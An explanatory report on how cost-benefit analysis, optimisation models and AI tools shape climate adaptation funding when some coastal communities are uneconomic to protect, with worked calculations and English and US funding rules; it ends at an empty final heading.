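# AI decision support for climate adaptation spending when some communities are uneconomic to protect

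## What it means for a place to be uneconomic to protect

Climate adaptation means changing buildings, land use and infrastructure so that a changing climate does less harm. Much of it is construction work, such as sea walls, drains and raised roads. Public bodies pay for most of it, because a sea wall earns no income and its only return is the damage it prevents. Private money made up about 1% of traceable adaptation finance in 2018, according to *Decision-Making Options for Managing Risk*, a chapter by New, Reckien and colleagues for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

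Adaptation finance here means the money that governments, development banks and climate funds spend on reducing harm from climate change, and there is far too little of it. According to Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026), a UN News story on the UN Environment Programme's annual estimate, developing countries will need roughly $305 billion a year by 2035. International public adaptation finance was between $28.2 and $31.7 billion in 2024. Even if governments triple their support, as they have agreed to try to do, it will cover 20 to 29% of the need.

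A place is uneconomic to protect when its defence would cost more than the damage it would prevent. This can be true even if engineers could build the defence and people have lived there for centuries. Funders have to choose between projects, and they usually rank them by estimated return per unit of money. Some inhabited places come near the bottom however the analyst calculates the returns. A kilometre of sea wall costs about as much in front of forty bungalows as in front of a city, where it would protect thousands of homes.

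### Four responses to a rising hazard

Most of the research concerns coasts, though the same choices arise on rivers and on thawing ground. Protection keeps water out with defences, which can be walls and dikes but also pumped sand or restored mangroves. Accommodation alters buildings to withstand the water, for instance by raising houses on stilts. Retreat moves people and assets away. The remaining option is to do nothing and take the losses as they come. (The IPCC also counts "advance", building new land out to sea, which growing cities like Singapore can afford and small villages mostly can't.)

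These options differ in how long they last. *Cities and Settlements by the Sea* (Glavovic, Dawson and colleagues, 2022), a review for the IPCC, found that accommodation is quick and cheap but reaches its limits comparatively early in some places. Protection lasts for decades, but it attracts new building behind the wall, which then needs protecting too. According to an IPCC fact sheet on sea-level rise, only avoiding new development and relocating existing development remove coastal risk in the coming decades, while all other measures delay the risk or leave some of it in place.

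Retreat removes the risk only if everyone goes. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection* (2019) represents partial retreat with α, the share of assets below a chosen height above sea level that have moved. A flood that stays below that height then does (1 − α) times the damage it would have done before. If 70% of the assets have moved, 30% of the damage remains. Somebody also still has to provide a road and a water main for the people who stayed.

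Doing nothing can be an official policy. Planners have earmarked much of the north coast of the Isle of Sheppey, in south-east England, for continued retreat. *Sheppey’s north coast is moving inland* (Jennings, 2026) describes how the ground cracked in May 2020 under Cliffhanger, a house at the cliff edge, and people from about 20 homes had to leave. Six years later, the local council was preparing to spend a little over £840,000 to help the island respond to erosion.

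### The arithmetic

Four terms carry the calculation, and one invented village is enough to show them all.

Expected annual damage is the sum of the damage from each possible flood, weighted by that flood's yearly probability. If the village faces only two kinds of flood, one with a 10% chance each year of doing £1 million of damage and another with a 1% chance of doing £20 million, its expected annual damage is 0.10 × £1 million + 0.01 × £20 million, or £300,000. Real models do the same calculation over a full range of flood sizes.

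A wall costs money now and prevents damage for decades, so the analyst converts both the costs and the benefits to present value, their worth today. The discount rate, r, is the yearly percentage used to shrink future costs and benefits, so a benefit B that arrives in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t. A million pounds of damage avoided fifty years from now has a present value of about £475,000 at a rate of 1.5%, and about £179,000 at 3.5%.

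The benefit-cost ratio is the present value of a project's benefits divided by the present value of its costs, and a project with a ratio below 1 fails the economic test. Suppose a £10 million wall would stop both floods for fifty years, ignoring maintenance and sea-level rise. At a discount rate of 3.5%, its benefits of £300,000 a year are worth about £7.0 million today, so the ratio is 0.70 and the wall fails. Changing only the discount rate, to 1.5%, raises the value of the benefits to about £10.5 million and the ratio to 1.05, so the wall passes.

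A village that passes the benefit-cost test may still go unprotected. If a fund runs out of money while it is still paying for projects with a ratio of 3, it will not reach the village's project, with a ratio of 1.05. Strictly, that village is economic to protect but unfunded.

A place can also be uneconomic to protect because another response costs less than the wall. The ratio above compares the wall only with doing nothing. Suppose the government could buy every house and clear the site for £6 million. At the 1.5% rate, doing nothing costs £10.5 million, the wall £10 million and the buyout £6 million. A program that selects the cheapest response will therefore select the buyout, even though the wall costs less than doing nothing.

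### How much of the coast fails the test

Daniel Lincke and Jochen Hinkel, of the research institute Global Climate Forum, ran this kind of calculation for the whole world in 2018. They divided the coastline into more than 12,000 segments and calculated whether protecting each one would cost less than the damage from leaving it unprotected. They repeated the calculation for 125 combinations of sea-level rise (30 to 190 centimetres by 2100), social and economic development, and discount rates, which reflect different ways of sharing costs between generations.

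Global Climate Forum's *Large scale coastal protection is cost-efficient* reports that protection paid for itself under every combination on 13% of the world's coastline, where 90% of the people in coastal floodplains live. On another 65% of the coastline, which holds 0.2% of the floodplain population, protection did not pay for itself under any combination.

| Result over 125 combinations | Coastline | Floodplain population | Floodplain assets |
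|---|---|---|---|
| Protection always pays | 13% | 90% | 96% |
| Depends on the assumptions | 22% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Protection never pays | 65% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The middle row, which follows by subtraction, probably deserves more attention than the other two. It covers the 9.8% of floodplain residents who live where whether protection is economic depends on the assumptions, so an analyst's choice of discount rate may determine whether they get a wall. They are also poorer than average, with 3.8% of the assets, or about two fifths of the average property per head.

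The 90% figure is encouraging, and it's a fair reason not to dismiss cost-benefit analysis of coasts as a means of abandoning people, but it depends on leaving retreat out of the options. *Protect or retreat?* (Lincke and Hinkel, 2018) considered retreat as well as protection, and the share of coastal people whom it was robustly economic to protect fell to 75%. Retreat plays the same role in this global analysis as the buyout does in the invented village. The difference falls mainly on rural and thinly populated coasts.

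The segments are also long, averaging tens of kilometres, so a hamlet that shares one with a city counts as protected even if no one would extend the wall to reach it. The number of people in places that are uneconomic to protect could therefore be higher than the table shows.

### Retreat, relocation and abandonment

Managed retreat is the deliberate, organised withdrawal of people and buildings from a hazardous place, either household by household or as a whole. For example, a government might buy flood-prone houses from willing sellers and demolish them. *Insights From Managed Retreat Projects in Europe* lists 44 cases, built or planned, in 11 countries, the largest involving more than 1,500 households. Planned relocation is a form of managed retreat in which a community moves together to a new site with public support. The IPCC has used the two terms more or less interchangeably, but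 the distinction matters because scattered buyouts can break up a community even when every household reaches safety.

Abandonment means ending or refusing protection of an inhabited place without a funded alternative that its people accept. A place can be abandoned without anyone deciding to abandon it.

Hemsby, a village on sandy cliffs in Norfolk, England, is a clear case. Great Yarmouth Borough Council has planning permission for a 1.3-kilometre bank of rock to slow the erosion. In 2023 the council's leader said it would cost £20 million, compared with a budget of £12–13 million for the whole borough the following year (ITV News, *Hemsby villagers feel 'abandoned' over sea defence funding ahead of winter storms*, 2023). The main outside source of funding would be a central government grant that depends largely on the number of homes at risk, and a scheme this expensive needs hundreds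 of homes at risk (Great Yarmouth Borough Council, *Joint statement on erosion at Hemsby*).

The council did not apply for the grant because its partners' money was not in place. An application needs all of that money in place first, according to Great Yarmouth Borough Council's *Hemsby and coastal erosion*. One possible partner, the water company Anglian Water, said it could not yet contribute because the project did not have full approval, according to the BBC's *Hemsby not eligible for sea defence cash, says Anglian Water*. But the project could not get that approval without the money. Meanwhile, the village was about to lose another five houses.

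The council leader told ITV, "We will never abandon the people of Hemsby", and nobody had voted to abandon them. By July 2025 the council was looking for funds to relocate the residents at highest risk (Great Yarmouth Borough Council, 2025). If it found the money and the residents agreed to move, the same loss of land would count as managed retreat.

A ranking tool can have the same effect as this loop of rules and leave even less of a record. If a village ranks 212th and the money runs out after the 150th, the village gets no funding, but there is no formal refusal to appeal.

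### Who pays and who decides

In England, the national flood programme provides grants and local councils find the rest of the money. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shares the cost of buying out flooded homes with local governments. *Equity Implications of Federal-Local Cost-Sharing in Flood Buyouts* (2026) models this arrangement as a game between the two levels of government and the homeowners. The help can come too late. Owners on eroding American coasts usually have plenty of warning before a house falls, yet most houses stay in place until they collapse. Hersher and Kellman (2026), in *People's houses are collapsing into the ocean*, attribute this to the lack of any other option from FEMA.

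Poorer countries depend more on outside funding. Development banks lend to them, and climate funds, financed by donor governments, mostly give grants. The funds' support for adaptation rose in 2024, according to Greening the Blue's *UNEP’s Adaptation Gap Report 2025 Warns of “Running on Empty”*. A national ministry typically chooses which projects to propose, so a remote district can be left out before any bank or fund learns of it.

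The right to decide and the power to pay often belong to different bodies. Glavovic and colleagues note that Alaska Native villages are already relocating away from eroding coasts. Their tribal governments can choose to move and select a site, but they depend on federal and state agencies for most of the money. An agency that declines to pay has not formally overruled the village, but the village stays on the eroding coast.

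### Where AI comes in

Three kinds of AI tool feed into these decisions. The most common kind estimates hazard and damage. Machine learning models, which find patterns in past data, forecast floods and identify buildings in satellite images, and the results go into figures like the £300,000 above. *AI and Climate Resilience Governance*, by Mehryar, Yazdanpanah and Tong, reviewed 244 studies that applied AI to climate risk and found that 64% only assessed risk. Tools for setting priorities were scarce, which the paper links to how subjective and place-specific that work is.

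An optimiser is a program that sets priorities by searching possible plans for the one that scores best on a stated objective. Some optimisers use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a sequence of decisions by trial in a simulation that scores the results. *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (2025) applies this to flood defence for Manhattan, with a program that adjusts the defences as new observations of sea-level rise come in. In Princeton Engineering's plain-language account of the work, a seawall that protects everyone may prove too costly, and residents would then be "encouraged or compelled to leave threatened communities". Encouraging people to leave is very different from compelling them to, but an objective made up only of costs and damage does not distinguish between the two. *The economically optimal mix and timing of coastal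 adaptation in Europe* (Völz, Hinkel and colleagues, 2026) applies optimisation at the scale of a continent.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the third kind. They draft appraisals and advise officials. *EcoScapes* (2025) is one such system for smaller cities, which often lack the money and staff to plan for themselves. Its designers worry that language models tend to hallucinate, or state false things fluently, and point to systems that tie their answers to IPCC reports as a partial remedy.

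Each kind of tool can contribute to a place being abandoned in a different way. A damage model that misses half the houses in a village halves the estimated benefit of defending it. An optimiser with perfect data can still leave the village unprotected if its objective counts only property, and a language model can make that result sound reasonable enough for a busy official to approve.

Correcting the first and last of these is mostly a matter of accuracy. The optimiser is harder to correct because it may be working as its builders intended. Suppose a ministry gives it a budget and a map, and the best-scoring plan leaves eleven inhabited villages undefended. If the tool simply returns that plan, the villages may appear only as unfunded projects. If it rejects every plan that leaves anyone undefended, the budget could go on a few very expensive walls while far more people elsewhere stay at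 risk, or there may be no plan to return. A workable design has to fall between these two, and the right point depends first on how the optimiser came to exclude those villages.

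## Tracing how an optimiser arrives at retreat

An optimiser adds up a few costs for each possible plan and returns the plan with the lowest total, even if that plan leaves a village undefended. In the European study by Völz and colleagues, those costs are public, so a reader can trace the calculation for a given place and see which numbers determine its outcome. The program uses no machine learning. It takes 41,327 coastal floodplains one at a time and searches for the cheapest combination of dikes, flood-proofing and retreat in each, from 2020 to 2150.

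A floodplain here means a connected area of land below the level of a 1-in-100-year flood plus two metres for future sea-level rise. The new model is much less likely to group a hamlet with a city than an older model of the same family, which divided Europe into only 1,810 segments. Under medium emissions, central London gets higher defences, while a marshy floodplain with 37 kilometres of coast on the outer Thames estuary keeps its present defences until 2030 and then switches to retreat.

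### The calculation for one floodplain

Three settings describe a floodplain at any date: the height of its dike, the height below which everyone has moved away, and whether its buildings have flood-proofing. The program can choose among ten dike heights and five retreat heights, with or without flood-proofing, which makes about a hundred combinations. Every ten years it can raise a dike, give one up, or change the other settings, but it can't reverse a retreat. Retreat removes every person and building below the retreat height, so the program can't represent the partial retreat that is common in real life.

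Each setting has a price, and several of these prices depend on local GDP per head. This is the value of what a place produces in a year divided by its number of residents, and it serves as a rough measure of their income.

| Item | How the model prices it |
|---|---|
| Building or raising a dike, per kilometre | 0.3 × c + 0.7 × c × u, where c is the national cost of one metre of height and u is the number of metres added |
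| Dike upkeep | 1% of the construction cost each year |
| Retreat | 6 × local income per head, for each person moved |
| Flood-proofing to one metre | About $8,600 per person, adjusted by country |
| Assets exposed to floods | 2.8 × local income per head, for each resident |

A flood of depth w metres destroys a share w/(w + 1) of the value of the assets it reaches, so one metre destroys half and three metres destroy three quarters. A dike prevents all damage unless the flood rises above its top, in which case the damage is the same as if there were no dike.

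The program then minimises the total of all these costs. If t is the number of years since 2020, and the discount rate is 3%, the total for one floodplain is the sum over all the decades of

(1/1.03)^t × [construction, moving and flood-proofing + 10 × (yearly upkeep + expected annual damage)].

To find the lowest total, the program works backwards. It starts with the last decade and finds the cheapest action for every combination of settings the floodplain could have by then. It then does the same for the decade before, adding the later costs it has already calculated, and continues back to 2020. This method, called dynamic programming, is exact, meaning that no cheaper plan exists within the options and numbers the researchers supplied.

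The program also makes poor choices near the end of the period it covers. It doesn't count damage after 2150, so after 2130 the remaining benefits of raising a dike no longer cover the cost. The program then stops raising dikes, and flood damage starts to climb again. Völz and colleagues point this out and recommend updating such assessments regularly. A tool with a thirty-year horizon would have the same problem much sooner.

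### What the program chose for Europe

Under medium emissions, the cheapest plan for 2150 uses retreat along 22% of Europe's coastline, protection along 9%, a combination of the two along 1.6%, and flood-proofing alone along 0.2%. The remaining 68% needs no action, mostly because it is too steep to flood. Retreat alone therefore accounts for about two thirds of the coast that needs action.

These figures are, again, shares of coastline, not of people. *Migration, land loss and costs to 2100 due to coastal flooding* (Ballesteros, Lincke and colleagues, 2025) found that protection was the better choice in every scenario on 2.8% of the world's coast, where 78% of coastal residents live.

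The cheapest plan can differ greatly between neighbouring countries. In the Netherlands it protects 75% of the coast and retreats from 15%, while in Denmark it protects 12% and retreats from 61%. The model uses the same unit cost for a dike in both countries, so the difference must come from the land and how much there is to protect behind each kilometre of coast.

Flood-proofing is mostly a temporary measure. In Thessaloniki, Greece, the program flood-proofs the buildings around the port and the airport in 2030 and switches to dikes in 2080, when the sea has risen too far for flood-proofing to be worthwhile. Such switches come 32 years earlier on average under very high emissions than under low ones. In parts of France, Britain, Portugal and Scandinavia, people first leave a strip of land up to 1–3 metres above sea level. Around mid-century, the program adds a dike further inland to protect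 those who live behind it.

On 99% of the coastline where retreat is the cheapest response, the program selects retreat in the first step, so that it is in place by 2030. Völz and colleagues attribute this to economic growth, which makes every later move more expensive. Discounting normally favours delay, but growth offsets much of the benefit. Suppose income is $40,000 per head, so that moving one person today costs $240,000. At a 3% discount rate and with no growth, moving that person in ten years has a present value of about $179,000, a saving of 26%. If incomes grow by 2% a year, the saving shrinks to 9%. Waiting then saves money overall only if floods would destroy less than about 2% of the person's assets in an average year, compared with about 6% without growth.

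Over two thirds of the immediate investment, in dikes as well as retreat, would be optimal even if population and income stayed constant, because the model rates Europe's present defences as far too low. It puts expected annual damage at $121 billion in 2020 and at under $1 billion once the first measures are in place.

That starting figure looks too high. The cheapest plans still leave $1.25 trillion of flood damage, nearly all of it from the first decade. Of that, $867 billion falls on the Netherlands, which has not had a major flood from the sea since 1953, so the model probably understates Dutch defences. But a test that raised all existing defences by 20% increased the share of coast where action could wait until 2050 or later only from 2% to 5%.

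### How many residents justify a dike

The price list is short enough to work out by hand where the choice between a dike and retreat flips. Take one kilometre of low coast with no dike, and let each metre of dike height cost $10 million, close to the model's figure for Denmark and the Netherlands. A 2-metre dike then costs

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 10 × 2 = $17 million.

Upkeep at 1% comes to $170,000 a year. Paying that indefinitely has a present value of $170,000 / 0.03, or about $5.7 million, which brings the dike's total cost to $22.7 million, regardless of who lives behind it.

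The cost of retreat depends on how many people live there and what they earn. Where income is $40,000 per head, moving one person costs $240,000, so retreat is cheaper than the $22.7 million dike if fewer than about 94 people live on that kilometre. Where income is $10,000 per head, moving one person costs $60,000, and retreat is cheaper up to about 378 residents.

A village with 200 residents per kilometre would therefore get a dike if they each earned $40,000 a year and a plan for their removal if they each earned $10,000. The rule favours the dike only when the residents' combined income reaches about $3.8 million a year per kilometre. It also works against poor districts within a country, because the model prices the dike at a national rate and the residents at a local one. Distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person, would offset some of this.

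*The Global Economic Case for Immediate and Continuous Coastal Adaptation*, by Völz, Hinkel and colleagues, applies the method worldwide. It estimates that a metre of dike height costs $10.2 million per kilometre in both Senegal and the Netherlands. Yet the cheapest plan protects 79% of the Dutch coast at the shoreline and none of Senegal's, where it retreats from 77%. Low income alone doesn't determine the result. Dikes cost more in Nigeria than in either country, but the plan still protects 66% of its coast, presumably because many more people live along each kilometre.

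The hand calculation leaves out several things that the full model includes:

- **Residual damage.** Some floods will still rise above the dike. Adding their damage to the cost of the dike raises the number of residents needed to justify it.
- **Later raising.** The sea keeps rising, so the dike has to follow. Another half metre after fifty years, with its upkeep, adds about $2 million in present value and moves the threshold at $40,000 from 94 residents to about 103.
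- **Different dike costs.** At the model's price for Croatia, $3.1 million per metre, the threshold falls to 29 residents. At the British price of $11.2 million it is 106.

An existing dike changes the calculation even more. If a village already has a dike that is high enough, construction is a past expense and only the upkeep counts. At an income of $40,000, 24 residents per kilometre are then enough for keeping the dike to be cheaper than moving everyone. The European model takes present defences from a survey of coastal experts and fills the gaps with modelled estimates. Where it has neither, it assumes no protection. A village whose old dike is missing from the data may therefore need four times as many residents for protection to be cheaper than relocation in the model.

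The choice between retreat and doing nothing, by contrast, depends on the flood hazard. The cost of moving people and the damage they would suffer are both proportional to population and income, so those factors cancel out. This should mean that poverty alone never makes a place look safe, but missing data still can. In the global study, the cheapest plan does nothing on 98% of the coast of Tuvalu. Steep land can't explain this, because Tuvalu is a country of low atolls. Ballesteros and colleagues, using an older model of the same family, found that small island states were the worst affected relative to their size. When a tool returns "do nothing" for such a place, somebody should check whether the risk is low or people are missing from the data.

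### Where the factor of six comes from

The factor of six in the cost of retreat matters as much as the price of a dike, but it is much less well supported. Völz and colleagues say it is in line with an earlier study of coastal migration by two members of their team. But Bachner, Lincke and Hinkel (2022), in *The macroeconomic effects of adapting to high-end sea-level rise*, cite that same study and value migration at three times GDP per head. So do Ballesteros and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the European model, and they explain how they get the number. A resident's assets are worth 2.8 times local income and demolition adds 7%, which gives 2.8 × 1.07, or almost exactly 3.

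Three is thus roughly the cost of replacing the property that a person leaves behind. Six is double that, and the European paper doesn't itemise the difference. It could be a sensible allowance for land, roads and public buildings at the new site. It could also be a mistake in carrying the number over. The consequences are easy to calculate for the same 2-metre dike:

| Cost of moving one person | Threshold at $40,000 income | Threshold at $10,000 income |
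|---|---|---|
| 2 × income | 283 residents per km | 1,133 residents per km |
| 3 × income | 189 residents per km | 756 residents per km |
| 6 × income | 94 residents per km | 378 residents per km |
| 10 × income | 57 residents per km | 227 residents per km |

The higher number benefits people who want to stay, because dikes look better when retreat is expensive. An analyst who "corrected" the six to a three would double the population a village needs to justify its dike, even if nothing else changed. Anyone commissioning such a tool should ask where this number came from before asking about the algorithm. The costs of real relocations are better evidence for it than either convention.

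When the program selects retreat as the cheapest plan for a coast, the total includes the cost of moving people, which at this factor is $240,000 per resident where income is $40,000. A ministry that uses the result to refuse a dike and then doesn't pay for the move has abandoned the place, in the sense used here, rather than adopted the optimal plan. In the model, this is the option of doing nothing, which must cost more than retreat or the program would have selected it.

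### How sensitive the result is

Völz and colleagues ran the model eleven more times with different inputs. They changed the emissions scenario, set the discount rate to 1% and 5%, tried lower and higher costs for dikes and retreat, and made existing defences 20% lower and higher. Three further runs removed sea-level rise, economic and population growth, or both.

Emissions strongly affected when a place has to switch from one response to another, but had only a minor effect on how much of the coast is protected or abandoned. Adaptation costs and the discount rate affected that most. For a village near the threshold, the analyst's assumptions about costs and the discount rate may therefore matter more than how much the world warms.

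The tests checked the retreat factor of six by varying it from 2 to 10. Judging by the number of runs, though, the team probably changed dike and retreat costs together, with both low in one run and both high in another, so their effects would partly cancel out. With the model's low and high dike costs for the Netherlands ($5.4 million and $15 million per metre), the threshold at $40,000 income falls from 153 residents in the low-cost run to 85 in the high-cost run. If only the retreat factor changes, the threshold falls from 283 to 57. A buyer of such a tool would also want to see a test that changes only the retreat factor.

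A lower discount rate favoured the £10 million wall in the invented village because the alternative was to do nothing and suffer decades of damage. When the alternative is retreat, a lower rate can weaken the case for protection, because retreat is a single early payment while a dike needs upkeep for as long as it stands. At a rate of 1%, the upkeep of the 2-metre dike has a present value of $17 million, as much as building it, and the threshold at $40,000 rises from 94 residents to 142. At 5%, the threshold falls to 85. A low discount rate, which people who care about future generations often choose, therefore won't necessarily save more places.

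Völz and colleagues acknowledge many of the model's omissions. It covers only flooding from the sea, so it would miss the erosion that threatens Hemsby and the Isle of Sheppey. Dikes against river floods could add roughly 36% to the first round of investment. The model leaves out the cost of dismantling a dike when a place switches to retreat, and it assumes there is always room to build one. It may also underestimate population growth on sparsely populated coasts, and that growth would make retreat more expensive. It ignores future uses of the land, such as ports. It deliberately excludes legal, social and political considerations, and Völz and colleagues write that coastal decisions should not be based on economics alone.

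Protection is still the usual response in Europe, even though the paper's model favours retreat on more than twice as much coast as protection. The paper treats this gap as a strong reason to include retreat and flood-proofing in policy. But it is at least as plausible that governments are responding to things the model leaves out as that they are overlooking better options, and the model's results can't show which explanation is right.

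The approach is nonetheless being applied more widely. *The global economically optimal mix and timing of coastal adaptation to 2150*, a conference paper, describes extending it to more than 200,000 floodplains, with detailed results for Pacific islands.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Each run of the European program follows a single projection of sea level, so the program already has the sea level of 2100 as an input when it sets the first dike height in 2020. No planner has that information. The program never has to revise a plan, and its calculation leaves out the value of waiting for better information.

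Reinforcement learning removes that advantage. A simulator generates possible futures, and at each step the program receives only information a planner would have by then, like the current sea level and the height of the wall. The program picks an action, such as raising the wall by half a metre, and the simulator adds the cost of construction and of any flood that follows. After a very large number of simulated futures, the program has learned a rule that links each situation to the action with the lowest expected cost from then on. Officials would then measure the actual sea level, enter it, and read off the next step.

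An invented example shows why observation saves money. A city will need a $10 million wall if the sea rises slowly or a $20 million wall if it rises fast, and the two are equally likely. Building for the worst case costs $20 million now. The city could instead build the $10 million wall now and, if measurements after thirty years show a fast rise, add to it for $12 million. At a 3% discount rate, the second option has an expected cost of about $12.5 million, provided that the lower wall is good enough for the first thirty years.

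*Reinforcement learning-based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* reports that a learned rule for raising seawalls in Manhattan cut the expected net cost by 6 to 36% compared with conventional methods under moderate emissions, and by 9 to 77% under high emissions. The rule also did better at limiting rare, very expensive outcomes and lost less when its starting information about the climate was wrong. The last result probably matters most to planners, because today's projections will be wrong to some degree.

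The researchers then let the program choose accommodation and retreat as well as seawalls, and the expected cost fell by a further 5% under moderate emissions and 15% under high emissions. The 2024 preprint of *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* calls the retreat option "buyout", which suggests payment to owners. Manhattan is so dense and rich that it is about as far above the threshold for a dike as a coast can be. On a poorer and emptier coast, adding retreat would probably save a larger share of the cost by moving a larger share of the people.

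These savings come from a better search for the lowest cost, with no change to how cost is defined. If a willing sale and a forced one cost the same in the simulator, nothing in the training will favour the willing sale, however long it runs.

A better search can make retreat more likely for a village near the threshold. Suppose 80 people with incomes of $40,000 live along the kilometre of coast in the example. Retreat would cost $19.2 million and the dike $22.7 million. A crude program, or an official working from a spreadsheet, might miss the $3.5 million difference and choose the dike. A good optimiser will always find it. To keep the village where it is, someone has to make its protection a constraint and accept the extra cost of about $43,000 per resident.

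## Reading the funding rule that the tool will serve

The people who build an optimiser rarely choose its objective. A ministry or agency has usually published a formula for choosing between projects, and it buys a tool to apply that formula faster and to more places. The European model counted every cost, whoever paid it, but a ministry has its own budget to manage, so its formula may be quite different. A village may go undefended because of a clause that officials wrote years before anyone commissioned the software.

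### England: net benefits per pound of grant

In England, the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) provides the grants, and a public body called the Environment Agency manages the programme. New rules took effect in April 2026. Under the *Flood and coastal erosion risk management funding policy* (2025), a grant can cover the full cost of refurbishing an existing defence. For a new defence, it can cover 100% of the first £3 million and 90% of anything above that.

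These are ceilings, and more projects will qualify than the budget can cover. The Environment Agency therefore ranks them by a score, which the *Flood and coastal erosion risk management funding policy guidance* defines as

(present value of benefits − present value of costs) / Defra grant.

The costs in the top half are costs to the whole nation, including whatever local people pay. The bottom half contains only Defra's money.

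For example, a new £8 million scheme with net benefits of £10 million can receive at most £3 million + 0.9 × £5 million = £7.5 million from Defra, so its score is 10 / 7.5, or 1.33. If the council and local businesses contribute £4 million, the grant falls to £4 million and the score rises to 2.5. The wall, the homes behind it and the benefit-cost ratio of 2.25 are the same in both cases.

| Scheme | Net benefits | Local money | Defra grant | Score |
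|---|---|---|---|---|
| £8 million scheme, minimum local money | £10m | £0.5m | £7.5m | 1.33 |
| Same scheme, more local money | £10m | £4m | £4m | 2.50 |
| Better £8 million scheme in a poorer town | £15m | £0.5m | £7.5m | 2.00 |
| £10 million wall for the invented village | −£3m | £0.7m | £9.3m | −0.32 |
| Same wall, more local money | −£3m | £5m | £5m | −0.60 |

Places that can pay move up the list. The poorer town in the third row ranks behind the town that raised £4 million, even though the poorer town's scheme does 50% more good. Its scheme would need net benefits of £18.75 million to rank equally.

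Defra has a sensible reason for this. The £3.5 million it saves on the first scheme can pay for defences elsewhere, and a ministry with a fixed budget comes close to maximising total net benefits by working down a list in this order. The saved money reaches the poorer town only if the budget stretches that far down the list.

The last two rows use the village from the earlier example, whose wall had a ratio of 0.70 at a discount rate of 3.5%. Here local money lowers the score instead of raising it, because dividing negative net benefits by a smaller grant gives a more negative number. A program that sorts by score would therefore rank a village that raised £5 million below an identical village that raised almost nothing. Both would fail anyway, because part-funding can't turn negative net benefits positive, but the order of the failing projects would mislead anyone who used it to judge which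 village came closest to passing.

The tool must also handle costs consistently. Early cost estimates are usually too low, so applicants must add 60% to them for most schemes. They add only 30% for natural flood management, such as restored floodplains, and for flood doors and barriers on individual houses. A wall that engineers price at £5 million therefore enters the score at £8 million. If its benefits are worth £7 million, it passes on the engineers' estimate but fails on the official one. The percentages come from past projects and are probably fair on average, but a tool that mixes raw and adjusted estimates will produce a meaningless ranking.

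For Hemsby, the new rules look better than the old ones. A new £20 million scheme would be eligible for up to £18.3 million, leaving at least £1.7 million to find locally. Partners also don't have to sign binding agreements until the full business case, so an early application can include a best estimate of their contributions. That could ease the deadlock in which neither the grant nor the partners' money could be secured before the other. The scheme would still have to score well enough, and according to the guidance, benefits tend to be higher where homes and infrastructure are denser.

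### Why a minimum share guarantees nothing to one village

The English policy requires at least 20% of investment to go to the most deprived 20% of areas, and at least 40% to the most deprived 40%, over both the next three and the next ten years. It also reserves at least 4% of ten-year investment, or £300 million or more, for natural flood management. This implies a ten-year programme of roughly £7.5 billion, of which the most deprived 20% of areas would receive at least £1.5 billion.

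The minimum applies to the programme as a whole, partly because councils and others had warned that extra requirements on each project could deter investment. Suppose the programme spends £100 million and the plain ranking would send £14 million to the most deprived fifth. An optimiser would treat the 20% minimum as a constraint and meet it with the smallest loss of net benefits. It would drop the weakest £6 million of schemes elsewhere and add the strongest schemes it had left out in deprived areas, which would often be in towns. A deprived village near the bottom of the list would be no more likely to get a wall. If the plain ranking already sent £20 million to the most deprived fifth, the constraint would change nothing.

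The minimum is also based on population, not risk. If the most deprived fifth of areas suffered 30% of the country's flood damage, 20% of the money would still satisfy the rule. The Environment Agency measures deprivation with an area-based index, so a poor hamlet inside a comfortable district may not count as deprived.

### Heritage and benefits without a price

Under the English policy, appraisers can count much more than damage to buildings. The benefits include avoiding deaths, the cost of treating anxiety and depression after a flood, and losses to recreation, farmland and heritage. The policy doesn't set out how to value heritage.

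Some benefits are not given a monetary value because they are hard to quantify or because measuring them would take too much work for the size of the grant. These non-monetised benefits officially count towards value for money. The Treasury's review of the Green Book, its manual for appraising public projects, also called for less reliance on strict benefit-cost ratios. Defra responded that it would consider how to assess non-monetised benefits.

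The scoring formula in the April 2026 guidance has no term for losses that nobody has priced, such as the loss of a village chapel, and applicants aren't required to submit information about them. These losses therefore count for zero in the score. An official who knows the village might raise the chapel at a meeting, but a tool that ranks the whole country from the submitted figures can't take it into account unless its builders add a field for such losses and decide what happens when someone fills it in.

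### The United States: a pass mark, then points

FEMA requires a project to have a benefit-cost ratio of at least 1.0, according to its *Benefit-Cost Analysis* page. Applicants must use a FEMA-approved method, such as the agency's own spreadsheet calculator. FEMA never waives the requirement, but some projects can meet it with benefit figures that the agency has calculated in advance, and some qualify because a building has already suffered "substantial" damage.

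Projects that pass then compete on other grounds. The grant notice in DHS's *Fiscal Year 2024 & 2025 Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities*, from the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, offered $1 billion in 2026, with $757 million of it in a national competition. FEMA scores each entry out of 100:

| Criterion | Most points available |
|---|---|
| How complete the engineering design is | 30 |
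| Adoption and enforcement of building codes | 20 |
| Written account of how the project reduces risk | 20 |
| Applicant has not won in this competition before | 15 |
| Plans for managing the work | 10 |
| Small impoverished community | 5 |

The benefit-cost ratio itself earns no points, although applicants can describe the benefits behind it in their written account. Once a project's ratio has passed 1.0, finished drawings add more to its score than extra benefits do, so a tool that maximised the ratio would be solving the wrong problem. A village that can afford only a conceptual design gets 5 of the 30 points for design. The 5 points for poverty make up a fifth of the 25 it loses, and the 15 points for newcomers may help it more.

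The same notice requires that, for every property it buys, the local government give FEMA a signed statement that the owner took part voluntarily, however the buyout scores.

A pass mark doesn't show whether a cheaper option would have worked. In *A critical review of coastal retreat in the USA*, Young, Coburn and colleagues (2024) compared the cost of protecting two stretches of the North Carolina coast with the cost of buying out their most exposed oceanfront investment homes. The buyouts were cheaper in both places, even after counting the lost tax revenue. Yet retreat has happened mostly inland, in working-class communities, and almost never on resort coasts. Young and colleagues blame a system that bases public protection almost entirely on property values. They favour more retreat from such beaches, and their paper is only a short conference abstract, but the comparison is the right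 one to make. An optimiser that included buyouts among its options might recommend withdrawing from some expensive beachfronts that now get new sand at public expense.

### One rate, two results

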